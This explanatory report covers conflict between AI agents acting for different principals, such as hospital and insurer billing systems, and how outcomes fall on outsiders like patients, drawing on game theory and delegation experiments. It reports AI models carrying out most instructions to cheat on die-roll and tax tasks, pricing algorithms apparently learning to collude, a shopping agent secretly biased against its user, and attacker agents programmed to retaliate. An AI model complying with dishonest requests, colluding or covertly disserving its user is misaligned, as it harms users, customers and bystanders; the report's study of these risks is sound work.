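# Conflict between AI agents over outcomes for people outside the decision

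## Who acts, who is represented and who is left out

An AI agent is software, built on an AI model like those behind chatbots, that acts towards a goal with little or no step-by-step human direction. Companies, governments and individuals use agents to send bills, buy goods, bargain, set prices and guard computer networks. Agents acting for people who want different things increasingly interact, and the outcome often affects somebody who has no part in the exchange.

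In some disputes over hospital bills in the United States, the hospital's software reads a patient's record, picks the billing codes and files a claim. The insurer's software checks and rejects the claim, and the hospital's software drafts a reply. Meanwhile, the patient waits for treatment or to find out who will pay for it. Roy and S K reported for Reuters in March 2026 that hospitals and insurers were both turning to such tools, and an executive at the hospital chain Providence described the result to them as "AI fighting AI". In ENTtoday's *the battle of the bots comes to prior authorization*, Bruce Scott, a former president of the American Medical Association, said he expects the bots to keep answering each other while "the physicians and patients are stuck in the middle".

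The hospital and the insurer are *principals*, the people or organisations on whose behalf agents act. Whether their software always counts as an agent is debatable, because some of these tools only suggest a code or score a claim. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a survey for the Cooperative AI Foundation, that the line between agents and other AI systems is not always clear. The distinction makes little difference to the patient as long as one tool's output triggers the other.

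What passes from principal to agent is harder to pin down. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) defines *delegation* as the transfer of authority to carry out tasks on a user's behalf. The definition in *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) is more demanding, and includes responsibility, accountability and clear boundaries. The gap between the two matters when something goes wrong, because a hospital can easily give software the authority to file ten thousand claims without settling who answers for a wrong one. On either definition, though, delegation is a relation between whoever hands over the task and whatever takes it on. The patient does not come into it. (Agency law does make room for a third party, as *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) points out, though chiefly one who deals with the agent.)

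People who delegate a task to an agent also leave some things unspecified. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) discusses a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The user has not said which methods are acceptable, and probably has not thought about it. Much of what agents do to other people involves choices that users have left open in this way.

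### In, on and out of the loop

A common answer to worries about automation is to keep a "human in the loop". The best-known version of the phrase comes from the debate about robotic weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) distinguished three kinds of weapons by how they select targets and use force: only on a human command (human *in* the loop), under an operator who can override them (*on* the loop), or without any human input (*out of* the loop). Writers on AI agents have adopted this scheme with small changes. In *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026), a person in the loop approves each consequential action before it runs, a person on the loop watches alerts and steps in on exceptions, and a person out of the loop leaves the agent to act alone with occasional guidance.

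*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) offers a sharper test, based on whether a decision can be made without the person. If it can't, the person is in the loop, as a "gate". If it can, but the person could have stopped or changed it, the person is on the loop, as a "switch". For example, an insurer whose software holds every refusal until a reviewer signs it has a human in the loop. If refusals go out after an hour unless the reviewer objects, the human is only on the loop, even though the reviewer's screen may look much the same.

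The test applies to one decision process at a time. In Baum and Laux's example, a driver must confirm each lane change and can override the car's choice of route, but cannot intervene in emergency braking because it happens too quickly. A dispute likewise involves at least two processes. Suppose a billing specialist at the hospital has to release every claim. The law may already require human review on the insurer's side. According to KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026), Illinois allows only a "clinical peer" to refuse care as medically unnecessary, and the private plans in Medicare, the federal programme mainly for older people, must have a health professional review such refusals. Both companies can then truthfully say that a human is in the loop. The patient is not in either loop, since both processes would run the same without her. Nor is she on either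 loop, since she cannot halt the claim or the refusal before it takes effect.

Research on oversight has tended to overlook people outside the decision. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, observes that it usually centres on the professional who operates the system, such as a judge, physician or caseworker, and asks whether that person still exercises sound judgement. The answer is often discouraging. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe "approval fatigue", in which people who must approve prompt after prompt stop paying attention to what they approve. A conscientious clinician at the insurer serves a patient much better than a tired one. But the clinician works for the insurer and applies its plan, so curing the fatigue would not give the patient a say.

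### Three kinds of outsider

An *outsider* is someone whose outcome depends on a decision they cannot take part in. Some outsiders can do much more than others about a bad result.

Sometimes the outsider is the agent's own principal. Someone who tells an assistant to book a flight and then goes to bed cannot instruct or stop it until morning. The remedy open to such an *absent principal* is to instruct the agent, either by setting a price limit beforehand or by reading the log afterwards and changing the rules for next time. Baum and Laux count both as weak forms of being on the loop. Neither gets her money back if the ticket was non-refundable. Instruction also depends on her noticing that something is wrong. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) describes a shopping agent that the company running it has secretly set to favour certain sellers. The user receives an item that fits the request, but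 may never learn that a cheaper one was available.

The patient in the hospital dispute is a *subject*, an outsider whose case other parties' agents are disputing. She has no agent, but she can appeal. KFF explains that people with private health cover in the United States can appeal to the insurer and then ask for an external review by a body independent of the plan. An appeal can only follow a decision, and the patient needs information to make one. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) defines contestability as the provision of information that the person can use to demand that a decision be revoked. The same paper notes that when a machine only recommends and a human has the final say, the person also has to understand how the human used the recommendation. To protect patients, the law requires a clinician to take part in the insurer's decision, but this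 may also make a refusal harder to contest. Because the hospital and the insurer both use software, the patient may also have to work out whether the hospital's coding was at fault.

Everyone else affected by the outcome is a *bystander*, who is neither represented nor the subject of the dispute. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, imagines two states that use AI agents for cyberattack and defence. Each agent learns that aggression is the quickest way to its goal, and the conflict escalates. Anyone who depends on a network that the attacks knock out is a bystander. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) gives less dramatic examples, in which a booking agent cancels another passenger's travel or an office agent alters a record that a colleague shares.

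A bystander can usually do nothing, at least at the time. Shi and DiFranzo coded what a reader could learn from 63 public documents about agent systems, most of them research papers. Thirty clearly showed effects on third parties. Only one clearly showed how a person could challenge an action and get a review or a remedy, and it was a general design for contestable AI, not a description of a working agent. The figures don't measure how common such procedures are, because the documents were chosen for their detail, one person did the main coding, and companies may have complaint procedures that they do not publish. They do suggest that people who write about agents describe effects on third parties far more often than ways for third parties to respond. Even where a complaint procedure exists, a bystander who gets no notice and no reference number would not know where to complain.

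People can move between these positions. KFF reports that patients now use AI tools, some free and some paid, to write appeal letters. A patient who hands her appeal to such a tool becomes a principal in her own dispute, and she is an absent principal if the tool negotiates while she is in surgery.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Agents can hurt outsiders by failing to work together or by working together too well. Hammond and colleagues sort these failures by whether the agents share a goal and whether their cooperation is desirable.

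In *miscoordination*, agents share a goal but fail to achieve it. Hammond and colleagues trained two copies of GPT-3.5, a language model now several generations old, on different driving rules. One copy was trained on American rules, under which cars pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and the other on Indian rules, under which they pull over to the left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training. Both copies had the same goal of letting the ambulance through, and their failure would have affected the person inside it, who had no part in the decision.

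*Conflict* arises between agents whose goals differ but who could all gain from some agreement. Hammond and colleagues use the word for any outcome in such a setting that lies off the Pareto frontier, meaning another outcome would have left at least one agent better off and none worse off. This includes lawsuits, wars and the overfishing of a lake. Their example is GovSim, a test in which language models share a fishery, a pasture or a limited capacity to absorb pollution, and all gain in the long run if they all limit their use. Even the best of the 15 models that Piatti and colleagues tested in 2024 sustained the resource in only 54% of runs.

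*Collusion* is cooperation that nobody outside the arrangement would want. German petrol stations began to adopt adaptive pricing software widely in 2017. Where two stations competed, adoption raised margins by 28%, according to the 2020 study by Assad and colleagues on which the survey relies. Hammond and colleagues read this as strong evidence that the algorithms had learned to collude. Motorists paid more whether or not the stations had an understanding with each other. The higher margins do not by themselves prove that they did, and the software may not have needed one.

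Better models should reduce miscoordination, which is mostly a problem of communication and of predicting what others will do. Conflict and collusion stem from the agents' goals, however, and Hammond and colleagues warn that more capable agents may make both worse. They also list seven risk factors that can contribute to any of these failures: information asymmetries (one side knows what the other does not), network effects, selection pressures, destabilising dynamics such as feedback loops, problems of commitment and trust, emergent agency (a group of agents acquires goals or abilities that no member has), and multi-agent security.

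The frontier in the definition of conflict counts only the agents in the game, so ending a conflict between them is not always good for the people outside it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that fighting over a claim costs the hospital and the insurer $1,000 each, and that they can settle by moving $3,000 of the bill on to the patient and sharing the gain. Both companies come out ahead, and cooperation between them has not failed. Taken literally, the definition even rates a settlement that spares the patient as worse, because both companies could have done better by charging her. This problem falls under collusion, which is cooperation at someone else's expense.

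### What loyalty to the principal leaves out

Much of AI safety research concerns *alignment*, in the narrow sense of getting an AI system to act on the values and preferences of its principal. Even complete success at this would not by itself help a person who has no agent. If the hospital's agent and the insurer's agent each do exactly what their principals want, the dispute continues, because the hospital and the insurer want different things, and the patient is still waiting. She may wait longer than before if the agents make it easier for each side to add another round of argument.

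Principals are not indifferent to everyone else, so an agent's loyalty to its principal can also protect people outside the decision. A hospital generally wants its patients treated, and an agent loyal to the hospital will push for that too. The interests of hospital and patient largely coincide over whether the insurer should cover an operation, but they conflict when a more lucrative billing code leaves the patient with a larger share to pay. How much the agent's loyalty protects her depends on what the hospital wants, and she has no means of holding the hospital to it.

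*AI Agents and the Law* adds a legal limit, concluding that developers should train an agent to be loyal to its principal except where its actions would break the law. This rules out fraud, but many harms to outsiders are lawful, or no court has yet considered them. Economists call these harms *externalities*, a term that covers any harm or benefit that a decision brings to someone who took no part in it. Kolt argues that aligning one agent with one user is "too narrow" because of these effects. His example is an agent that runs an online shop and serves its owner faithfully by charging some customers unfairly or stocking goods that seriously damage the environment.

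Kolt would have agents promote a wider range of interests instead of showing "single-minded loyalty." He acknowledges that this leaves hard questions open, including whose interests should count and what an agent should do when they clash. Such agents would also be hard to sell, since a hospital shopping for billing software has little reason to pay for a product that makes concessions for the patient's benefit.

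## Why agents fight when other people bear the cost

A hospital's billing agent and an insurer's claims agent can each do what its owner wants and still leave both owners poorer than a settlement would have. Economists and political scientists explained similar failures in wars, lawsuits and price competition long before AI agents existed. Many of their models assume that the two sides bear the losses from their own fight. When patients, customers or neighbours bear some of those losses, the two sides have less reason to avoid fighting.

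### Loyal agents, poor results

*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) models several principals who each hand their decisions to one agent. Once such a *delegation game* starts, only the agents can act, so all the principals are absent principals. Each combination of the agents' actions gives every agent a payoff, which the agent pursues, and every principal a payoff, which reflects what that person wants. *Welfare regret*, the highest average payoff the principals could have had minus the average they got, measures how badly the agents have served them.

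Regret can come from a failure of *control*, where an agent does not act as its principal wants, or from a failure of *cooperation*, where the agents work badly together. Either failure can result from the agents' goals or their abilities. A car may take the motorway because its software prioritises speed when its passenger wanted the view, or because it miscalculated the route. Two cars may jam the same road because each has the goal of keeping the road to itself, or because they cannot communicate.

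In Sourbut and colleagues' example, two self-driving cars each choose between route A, a motorway, and route B, along a beachfront. A car's payoff is 6 for A and 2 for B. If both choose the same route, congestion reduces each car's payoff by 3 on A or 2 on B. The passengers' payoffs can differ from the cars', but suppose that control is perfect and they are the same.

Each car then does better on A whatever the other does. If the other car is on A, joining it yields 3, while B, the empty beach road, yields 2. If the other car is on B, A yields 6 and B yields nothing. Both cars therefore take A, and each passenger gets 3. If the cars had split up, one passenger would have got 6 and the other 2, for the best possible average of 4. Regret is therefore 1, although each car has done its best for its own passenger. The passenger on the beach road might well object to getting 2 instead of 3. For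 both passengers to gain, the cars would have to toss a coin or take turns, which would give each passenger 4 on average.

We can extend the original example by adding some people who live along the beachfront. They own no car, and together they lose 5 if any car takes route B.

| Routes | Passengers | Passengers' total | Residents | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both on A | 3 and 3 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
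| One on A, one on B | 6 and 2 | 8 | −5 | 3 |
| Both on B | 0 and 0 | 0 | −5 | −5 |

The residents are bystanders, and the cars' failure to cooperate protects them. Cooperation is worth 2 to the passengers, so it lowers the combined total for passengers and residents whenever it harms the residents by more than 2. The passengers would stay on the motorway if they had to compensate the residents. If the bystanders instead lived beside the motorway and lost 5 whenever both cars used it, cooperation would help them as well as the passengers.

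Principals can lose far more from poor cooperation than in the car example. Suppose two agents can each share or grab. Each principal gets 99 if both agents share and 1 if both grab. An agent that grabs alone gets 100 for its principal and leaves the other principal with nothing. Grabbing gets an agent's principal 1 more whatever the other agent does, so two loyal and competent agents both grab, and their principals end up with 1 each instead of 99. Sourbut and colleagues prove the general result that regret can come arbitrarily close to the full difference between the best and worst payoffs, even with perfect control and only one equilibrium (a set of choices from which no agent gains by changing its own choice alone).

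Their main theorem sets an upper limit on regret:

ŵ⋆ − ŵ(σ) ≤ (4K/n) Σᵢ m̂ᵢ(1 − IAᵢ) + r⋆[(w₀ − wₑ) + (1 − CC)(w⋆ − w₀)] + R(σ)

The left side is the principals' regret when their agents behave in the way σ. Hats mark the principals' payoffs, and letters without hats refer to the agents'. The right side adds up the things that can go wrong:

- **Misaligned agents.** IAᵢ is 1 if agent i has the same preferences as its principal and 0 if it has the opposite ones. The theorem weights each shortfall by m̂ᵢ, the strength of that principal's preferences. There are n principals, and K is a constant that depends on how one measures the distance between payoffs.
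- **Agents' mistakes.** w₀ is the agents' average payoff in the worst equilibrium if none of them errs. wₑ is the same figure for agents that make errors of a given size.
- **Poor cooperation.** w⋆ is the best average the agents could reach. CC, between 0 and 1, measures how much of the gap between w₀ and w⋆ they manage to make up by working together.
- **Mismatched scales.** r⋆ converts the agents' payoffs into the principals'. R(σ) is a remainder that disappears if the same conversion fits every pair, or if all the agents want the same thing. Otherwise even loyal, cooperative agents may give one principal's interests too much weight.

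For the two cars, alignment is perfect, neither car errs and the scales match, so only the cooperation term is left. CC is 0, w⋆ is 4 and w₀ is 3, so the limit on regret is 1, which equals the regret the cars produce.

The theorem has no term for the residents, so if the cars learned to cooperate perfectly, CC would rise to 1 and regret would fall to 0 even though the residents would lose 5.

Sourbut and colleagues also simulated random games with about ten outcomes each, changing one measure at a time and holding the others at 0.9. The principals did better as any measure rose. Alignment made more difference than ability, and the team attributes this to how easy it is to coordinate in such small games.

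### The settlement range

The cars in the example choose without negotiating. States and companies can usually talk before they fight, which makes a destructive fight harder to explain. Fearon (1995) showed in *Rationalist explanations for war* that two rational sides should nearly always be able to find a settlement that both prefer to war.

His model has two sides, A and B, dividing something worth 1. If they fight, A wins everything with probability p, and fighting costs them cA and cB. Fighting is therefore worth p − cA to A and 1 − p − cB to B. Any agreement that gives A more than p − cA but less than p + cB leaves both better off than fighting. This interval is the *settlement range*, and its width is cA + cB, the combined cost of the fight. In Fearon's example, two people can divide $100, or pay $20 each to fight for it with even odds. Fighting is worth $30 to each, so both prefer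 any split that gives each of them more than $30.

The result requires that neither side enjoys gambling with what is at stake, and that the sides can divide it finely enough. Under those conditions, a side's expected gain from fighting does not explain why it fought, because it would have gained more from some settlement in the range. Fearon finds three explanations that hold up for rational sides, and considers one much weaker than the others.

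*Private information* can hide the range, because each side knows things about its own strength and determination that the other does not, and has reasons to misstate them. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they would beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave his own side a 50% chance, so the two estimates added up to far more than 100%. Japan could not correct the Russians by announcing that its army was better than they thought, because they would have had no reason to believe it. In July 1914, German leaders discounted Russian warnings over Serbia because they knew Russia had a reason to bluff.

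A side that is unsure how much the other will tolerate also faces a trade-off, because a larger demand gains more if the other side gives in but is more likely to be refused. Fearon shows that if fighting would not be too damaging, the best demand usually carries some risk of war. A side can make its warnings more believable by doing something costly, such as mobilising troops, but this can also raise the risk of war.

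*Commitment problems* arise when a settlement exists but one side would later have a reason to break it. A declining power might accept a deal today if its rising rival could bind itself not to demand more once it is stronger. If nobody can enforce that promise, the declining power may prefer to fight while it still has a chance. Contracts address this problem by binding the sides in advance. So do some safe Pareto improvements, which change how agents will fight or bargain without leaving any principal worse off.

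The weaker explanation is *indivisibility*, where the disputed issue does not allow a compromise. For example, only one prince can sit on the Spanish throne. But the loser can take money or a concession on something else, and a lottery can divide a prize in expectation. Fearon mentions that Mafia families have used lotteries to allocate construction contracts. Powell (2006) argues that indivisibility is really a commitment problem. A lottery would settle most such disputes if something could hold the loser to the result.

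Even when one of these problems is present, the sides may still settle. According to *War Is in the Error Term*, Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and whether a particular dispute that meets them ends in war depends largely on chance.

Fearon points out that scholars of law and economics explain costly lawsuits in much the same way, so his model should also apply to a hospital and an insurer. Courts can enforce most settlements between them, so private information is probably the larger obstacle. The hospital knows what its records can prove, and the insurer knows how often it gives in on a second appeal. In Fearon's model, a statement that takes no effort or money to make conveys nothing, because a side with a weak case would make it too. Software may make this problem worse, because an appeal is poor evidence of a strong case if an agent can make any appeal forceful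 in seconds.

### When somebody else pays

The settlement range is only as wide as the cost of fighting that the two sides themselves expect to bear. Fearon treats each state as a single actor that bears the costs of its own wars. He calls cases where leaders enjoy the benefits of war while soldiers and citizens suffer the costs "very important empirically", but leaves them out of his analysis.

Suppose a hospital and an insurer dispute a sum of 100, and fighting would cost each side 20. The hospital puts its chance of winning at 55%, and the insurer puts its own at 50%. These add up to 105%, so at least one side is slightly too optimistic.

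If both sides bear their full costs, fighting is worth 55 − 20 = 35 to the hospital and 50 − 20 = 30 to the insurer. These add up to 65 of the 100 at stake, so the two sides can agree on any payment to the hospital between 35 and 70.

Now suppose that each side bears only a tenth of the cost of its fight and the rest falls on other people, such as patients who wait for treatment. Fighting is now worth 55 − 2 = 53 to the hospital and 50 − 2 = 48 to the insurer. They would need at least 101 between them to settle, and there is only 100 to divide, so they fight. They fight whenever they bear less than an eighth of the total cost of 40, because they then lose less than 5 by fighting, and the amounts they expect to win add up to 5 more than the prize.

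The fight costs 40 in either case. In the second case, the hospital and the insurer pay 4 between them, and outsiders pay the other 36. Only a gap of 1 prevents a settlement. The outsiders would be better off contributing 2 to a settlement than losing 36, but nobody has asked them and they have no way to make the offer.

Pushing costs on to outsiders leaves the two sides much less room to disagree about who would win. If they bore the full costs, they could disagree by up to 40 percentage points and still reach a deal. When they bear only a tenth, a disagreement of 4 points is enough to rule one out. The shift in costs does not start this fight by itself, because if the two beliefs summed to exactly 100%, a range 4 wide would remain and the sides could still settle.

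Jackson and Morelli (2007), in *Political Bias and War*, show that a fight can start even when nobody is too optimistic about winning. They define a leader's *political bias* as the leader's share of the gains from war divided by the leader's share of what the country puts at risk. A ruler who would take 30% of the spoils but owns 10% of the country's wealth has a bias of 3. Prestige, power or better chances of re-election can also raise a leader's bias. A leader who would lose office after a defeat may have a bias below 1.

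In one of their examples, two countries each have wealth of 100 and even odds of winning. A war destroys a tenth of each country's wealth, and the winner takes 40% of the loser's. For a typical citizen, the expected loss of 30 outweighs the expected gain of 20. A leader multiplies that gain by the bias, so a leader with a bias above 1.5 would attack unless the other country paid for peace.

An unbiased leader would pay up to 10 to avoid the war, and a leader with a bias of 3 would accept no less than 10. If the second leader's bias is above 3, no payment satisfies both. If both leaders have a bias of 3, war is certain, even though everyone knows the true odds and the countries can pay each other. Two unbiased leaders can always avoid a war if they can make payments and enforce the agreement. Jackson and Morelli suggest that this may help explain why democracies rarely fight one another, if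 their leaders are less biased on average.

An AI agent could have the same kind of bias without a leader. Suppose a hospital measures its billing agent by the money it recovers and sets no penalty for delay. The agent will give full weight to the money and ignore the harm from delay, even if that harm falls on the hospital. In that case, the hospital has failed to control the agent and has a reason to correct it. If delay harms only the patient, the agent is serving the hospital's financial interest well, and the hospital has less reason to change it.

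### Sending a tougher agent

A principal may also choose a biased agent on purpose. In Jackson and Morelli's example, if both countries have unbiased leaders, there is no war and neither country pays the other. If only one country picks a leader with a bias of 3, its citizens collect 10 from the other country without fighting. If both do, they go to war and each loses 10 on average. When the countries do not know how valuable the spoils will be, one may still choose a leader tough enough to win a large payment, accepting some chance of war.

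Economists call this *strategic delegation*. Thomas Schelling wrote in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a bargainer can gain by sending someone who is unable or unwilling to concede. John Vickers in 1985, and Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd in 1987, applied the idea to companies whose owners set their managers' goals.

Suppose two firms make the same product and each decides how many units to make. Profit per unit is 30 minus the total number of units the two firms make. An owner can tell the firm's agent to maximise profit, or to count each unit sold as worth 6 more than the profit it brings. These numbers are invented, but the logic is the same as in the models of the 1980s.

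| Instructions | Units made | Profit per unit | Owners' profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both agents maximise profit | 10 and 10 | 10 | 100 and 100 |
| One agent counts the extra 6 | 14 and 8 | 8 | 112 and 64 |
| Both agents count the extra 6 | 12 and 12 | 6 | 72 and 72 |

An agent with the extra 6 in its goal will produce more than a profit-maximising firm would. The rival's agent expects this and cuts back. The aggressive agent's owner earns 112 instead of 100 because the agent does not share the owner's goal. The other owner then does better by using an aggressive agent too, earning 72 instead of 64. Both owners end up with 72, less than the 100 each would have earned if both agents had only maximised profit.

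Their customers gain, however, because the price falls by 4 when both owners send aggressive agents. Fershtman and Judd found the reverse when firms compete by setting prices. Each owner then prefers an agent that keeps prices high, because this encourages the rival to raise its prices too, and customers pay more. Strategic delegation can therefore help or hurt bystanders, depending on how the agents compete.

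An aggressive agent only works as intended if the other side knows about it and believes it will stay aggressive. If an owner switches to one secretly, the owner gets the extra output but the rival does not retreat. Publishing a rule written into software seems a good way to show commitment, but it proves little by itself because the owner can quietly replace the rule an hour later. Sourbut and colleagues take each principal's agent as given, so they do not analyze this contest. In their model, misalignment raises the limit on the principals' average loss. In the example of the two firms, one misaligned agent lowers the average profit from 100 to 88, but its own principal gains 12.

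### Harm to others as leverage

A side that cares about outsiders is more willing to settle, and this can cost it money. In the earlier example, the insurer and the hospital are dividing a sum of 100, both agree that the odds are even, and fighting costs each of them 20. The hospital would let the insurer keep up to 70 rather than fight. Now suppose the hospital counts the patient's wait as a further loss of 20. Its total loss from fighting rises to 40, and it would let the insurer keep up to 90. Fearon shows that a side that can make a final offer, and knows the other's costs, does best by demanding the most the other will accept. The insurer can therefore gain another 20 without threatening anybody, as long as it is willing to let the patient wait.

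This complicates Kolt's proposal that agents should promote a wider range of interests than their user's. If only one of two agents considers the patient's interests, the other can exploit that. The patient may still be better off, because the dispute ends sooner. But the hospital whose agent considered the patient is worse off, and it may respond by choosing an agent that does not consider patients at all.

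In an outright threat, one side creates the danger itself. Suppose an attacker's agent can shut down a hospital's network at a cost of 2 to the attacker, and the hospital would pay up to 30 to prevent the resulting harm to patients. The attacker demands 25. If the hospital believes the threat, it is better off paying. If the hospital's agent gave no weight to patients and the attacker knew this, the attacker would have nothing to gain from the threat. The patients are involved only because the hospital cares what happens to them.

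Carrying out a threat like this after a refusal costs the attacker 2 and brings in nothing, so a purely self-interested attacker would have no reason to do it unless it wanted a reputation for future threats. Jesse Clifton's research agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (2020), treats credibility as a central topic. AI systems may be better than people at showing others in advance how they will act. That would help with commitment problems by making promises easier to believe, but it would also make threats more credible. An attacker could program an agent to retaliate after any refusal and let the hospital inspect the code.

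The hospital could also use an agent that never pays. If attackers know this before they choose a target, they may leave its patients alone. But if an attacker has already programmed its agent to retaliate, or does not believe the hospital, the patients are harmed rather than either principal. Both principals may have had good reasons for choosing an agent that cannot back down.

### What people ask their agents to do

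These models take the principals' goals as fixed, but handing a task to an agent may change what people choose to ask for. The experimental evidence on this is mixed.

In *Human Cooperation When Acting Through Autonomous Machines* (2019), Celso de Melo, Stacy Marsella and Jonathan Gratch studied a social dilemma, in which each person gains by acting selfishly but all do better if everyone cooperates. People who programmed a self-driving vehicle ahead of time cooperated more than people who made the same kind of choice as drivers. The researchers think this is because programming makes the immediate selfish reward less prominent in people's minds. The experiments involved 1,225 volunteers, according to USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *Programming Autonomous Machines Ahead of Time Promotes Selfless Decision Making* (2019). Gratch had expected the opposite because earlier work on human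 go-betweens had suggested that AI representatives might make people more selfish, he says in the U.S. Army's *Pre-programming autonomous machines promotes selfless decision-making*.

Other experiments have produced results consistent with those of de Melo's team. In a *collective-risk dilemma*, members of a group must contribute enough to reach a shared target or risk losing what they have kept. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports that people who acted through artificial agents cooperated more. Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) review this work in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* and note that groups reached the target more often with agents, whether people programmed an agent or picked a ready-made one. They suggest that delegation acts as a commitment, since people cannot change course in anger or alarm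 once the game starts. However, the gains were very unequal, and most participants said afterwards that they would rather play for themselves.

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) found that people became less honest when they delegated. In the first of its 13 experiments, 597 people saw ten die rolls on a screen and earned one US cent for each point they reported, so reporting a six always paid best. Some people reported the rolls themselves. Others delegated the reports to a simple program, and the researchers varied how these people instructed it. A second experiment, in which 801 people could choose whether to delegate, gave nearly the same results.

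| How people reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | about 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each possible roll | about 75% |
| Chose example data to train the program | about 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

Someone who writes a rule to report a one as a six has to spell out the lie, while someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the lie to the program. Kolt's user with the $1 million target is much more like the person turning the dial.

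In later experiments, people wrote their instructions in ordinary language, for either a human or an AI model. In the die-roll task, Köbis and colleagues found no evidence that people were more likely to ask a machine to cheat than a human. But the machines were more likely to comply. Across two tasks, human agents carried out roughly 25% to 40% of instructions to cheat as much as possible, although refusing cost them money. Four AI models carried out about 95% of such instructions in the die-roll task and about 60% in a task about tax.

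The models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now several generations old, so these rates may not describe current models. Warnings reduced cheating, and the most effective was an explicit ban on misreporting, added to the end of the user's instructions. General reminders about honesty did less, which is a problem for developers because they cannot write a separate ban for every task.

The two groups of experiments differ in several ways. De Melo's team asked people to decide in advance how a vehicle should behave, which may have led them to consider the whole situation. The dial in the die-roll task let people avoid thinking about the details. But deciding in advance cannot fully explain the difference in results, because people who wrote explicit rules for the die rolls also decided in advance and were still less honest than people who reported the rolls themselves.

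The experiments also offered different rewards for behaving well. Cooperating in a social dilemma can benefit the participant if others cooperate too, while reporting a die roll honestly brings only a clear conscience. The experiments measured different things as well, since a person can be generous to fellow players and still lie to the experimenter. None of them varied both the type of instruction and the type of task, so they cannot show how much each contributes.

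Choosing an agent is another way to avoid giving an explicit order. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* describes an experiment by Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber in which people who had to pick a human agent to donate on their behalf tended to pick the ones who gave least. Köbis and colleagues found a similar preference for dishonest agents, and people were more willing to pick a completely dishonest machine than a completely dishonest human. Experience can also change people's instructions. Mell, Lucas and Gratch found that dealing with an artificial agent could change, often dramatically, which negotiating tactics people would endorse. A company that starts with a fair-minded agent may not keep it after a few hard negotiations.

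The cooperative behaviour in the driving and collective-risk experiments mostly benefited other players. The players could all have gained at the expense of someone outside the game, like the two cars that split up, and the result would still have counted as a success. The tax task is closer to an outsider's situation. Participants earned money by sorting numbers and then had to declare it. The Red Cross received 35% of whatever they declared, so any income they left out reduced the donation. People who instructed a machine wanted it to declare 82.9% of their income on average, compared with 85.0% for people who instructed a human. The difference is small, but the charity also depended on the agent refusing dishonest requests, and the machines refused less often than the humans.

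## Insurers' and hospitals' AI in disputes over patients' claims

When an American patient needs a planned operation, the hospital and the insurer may disagree beforehand about whether the insurer will cover it, and afterwards about how much the insurer owes. Hospitals and insurers use AI in both disputes. The table follows an invented patient with private insurance who needs bowel surgery.

| Step | Whose AI acts | What its owner wants | Who bears the cost | What the patient can see or do |
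|---|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor records the visit and asks for approval | Hospital's | A complete request that the insurer will accept | Hospital | Ask for her medical record |
| The insurer reviews the request | Insurer's | Cheap, quick decisions and less spending on care | Insurer, while the patient waits | Very little until the decision |
| The insurer refuses, the hospital appeals and the insurer replies | Both | A reversal for the hospital, a refusal that stands for the insurer | Both companies, while the patient waits longer | Read the refusal, appeal, then ask for an external review |
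| The hospital codes the stay and bills for it | Hospital's | The highest payment the record supports | Insurer, and the patient through her share | See the bill, but rarely the reasoning behind the codes |
| The insurer lowers a code and the hospital objects | Both | A smaller payment for the insurer, a larger one for the hospital | Both companies | Query the bill or the insurer's statement |

Companies rarely publish the exact goals they set for these tools, but they do disclose how much they expect to save. UnitedHealth Group expected AI to save it nearly $1 billion in 2026, and the hospital chain HCA Healthcare expected to save about $400 million, according to PYMNTS's *Algorithms Now Argue Over Your Medical Bill*.

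### Approval before the operation

The first AI a patient encounters is often a *scribe*, software that listens to the consultation and drafts the doctor's notes. Other hospital software uses the notes to request *prior authorisation*, the insurer's advance agreement to cover a treatment. The insurer's software then sorts the requests, compares them with the plan's rules and passes the harder ones to staff.

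The best figures on insurers' use of AI come from a 2024 survey by the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, the body of state insurance regulators. Of 93 insurers in 16 states, 84% used AI or machine learning, but KFF notes that this covers a broad range of tasks, including programmes for managing chronic disease. *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* (Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues, 2026) gives narrower figures from the same survey: 44% used AI to decide claims and 37% used it for prior authorisation. The survey counted insurers, not decisions, so the 37% may include both insurers whose software approves a few routine scans and others whose software handles every request.

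A January 2026 article in Health Affairs by Mello's team drew on a review of the products that AI vendors advertise online. Most served either insurers or providers, but a few vendors sold to both and tried to get the two sides to work from the same data and rules.

Shared data would help with some disputes. In January 2026, the Peterson Health Technology Institute, a non-profit research body, brought together leaders from hospitals, insurers, technology companies, investment firms and federal agencies. Its report on the meeting, *Administrative AI* (2026), separates approval requests that fail on medical grounds from those that fail on paperwork. Four large insurers require approval for more than 5,000 procedures between them, but all four require it for only 3% of those procedures. A hospital can therefore send an insurer a medically sound request that leaves out something only that insurer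 asks for.

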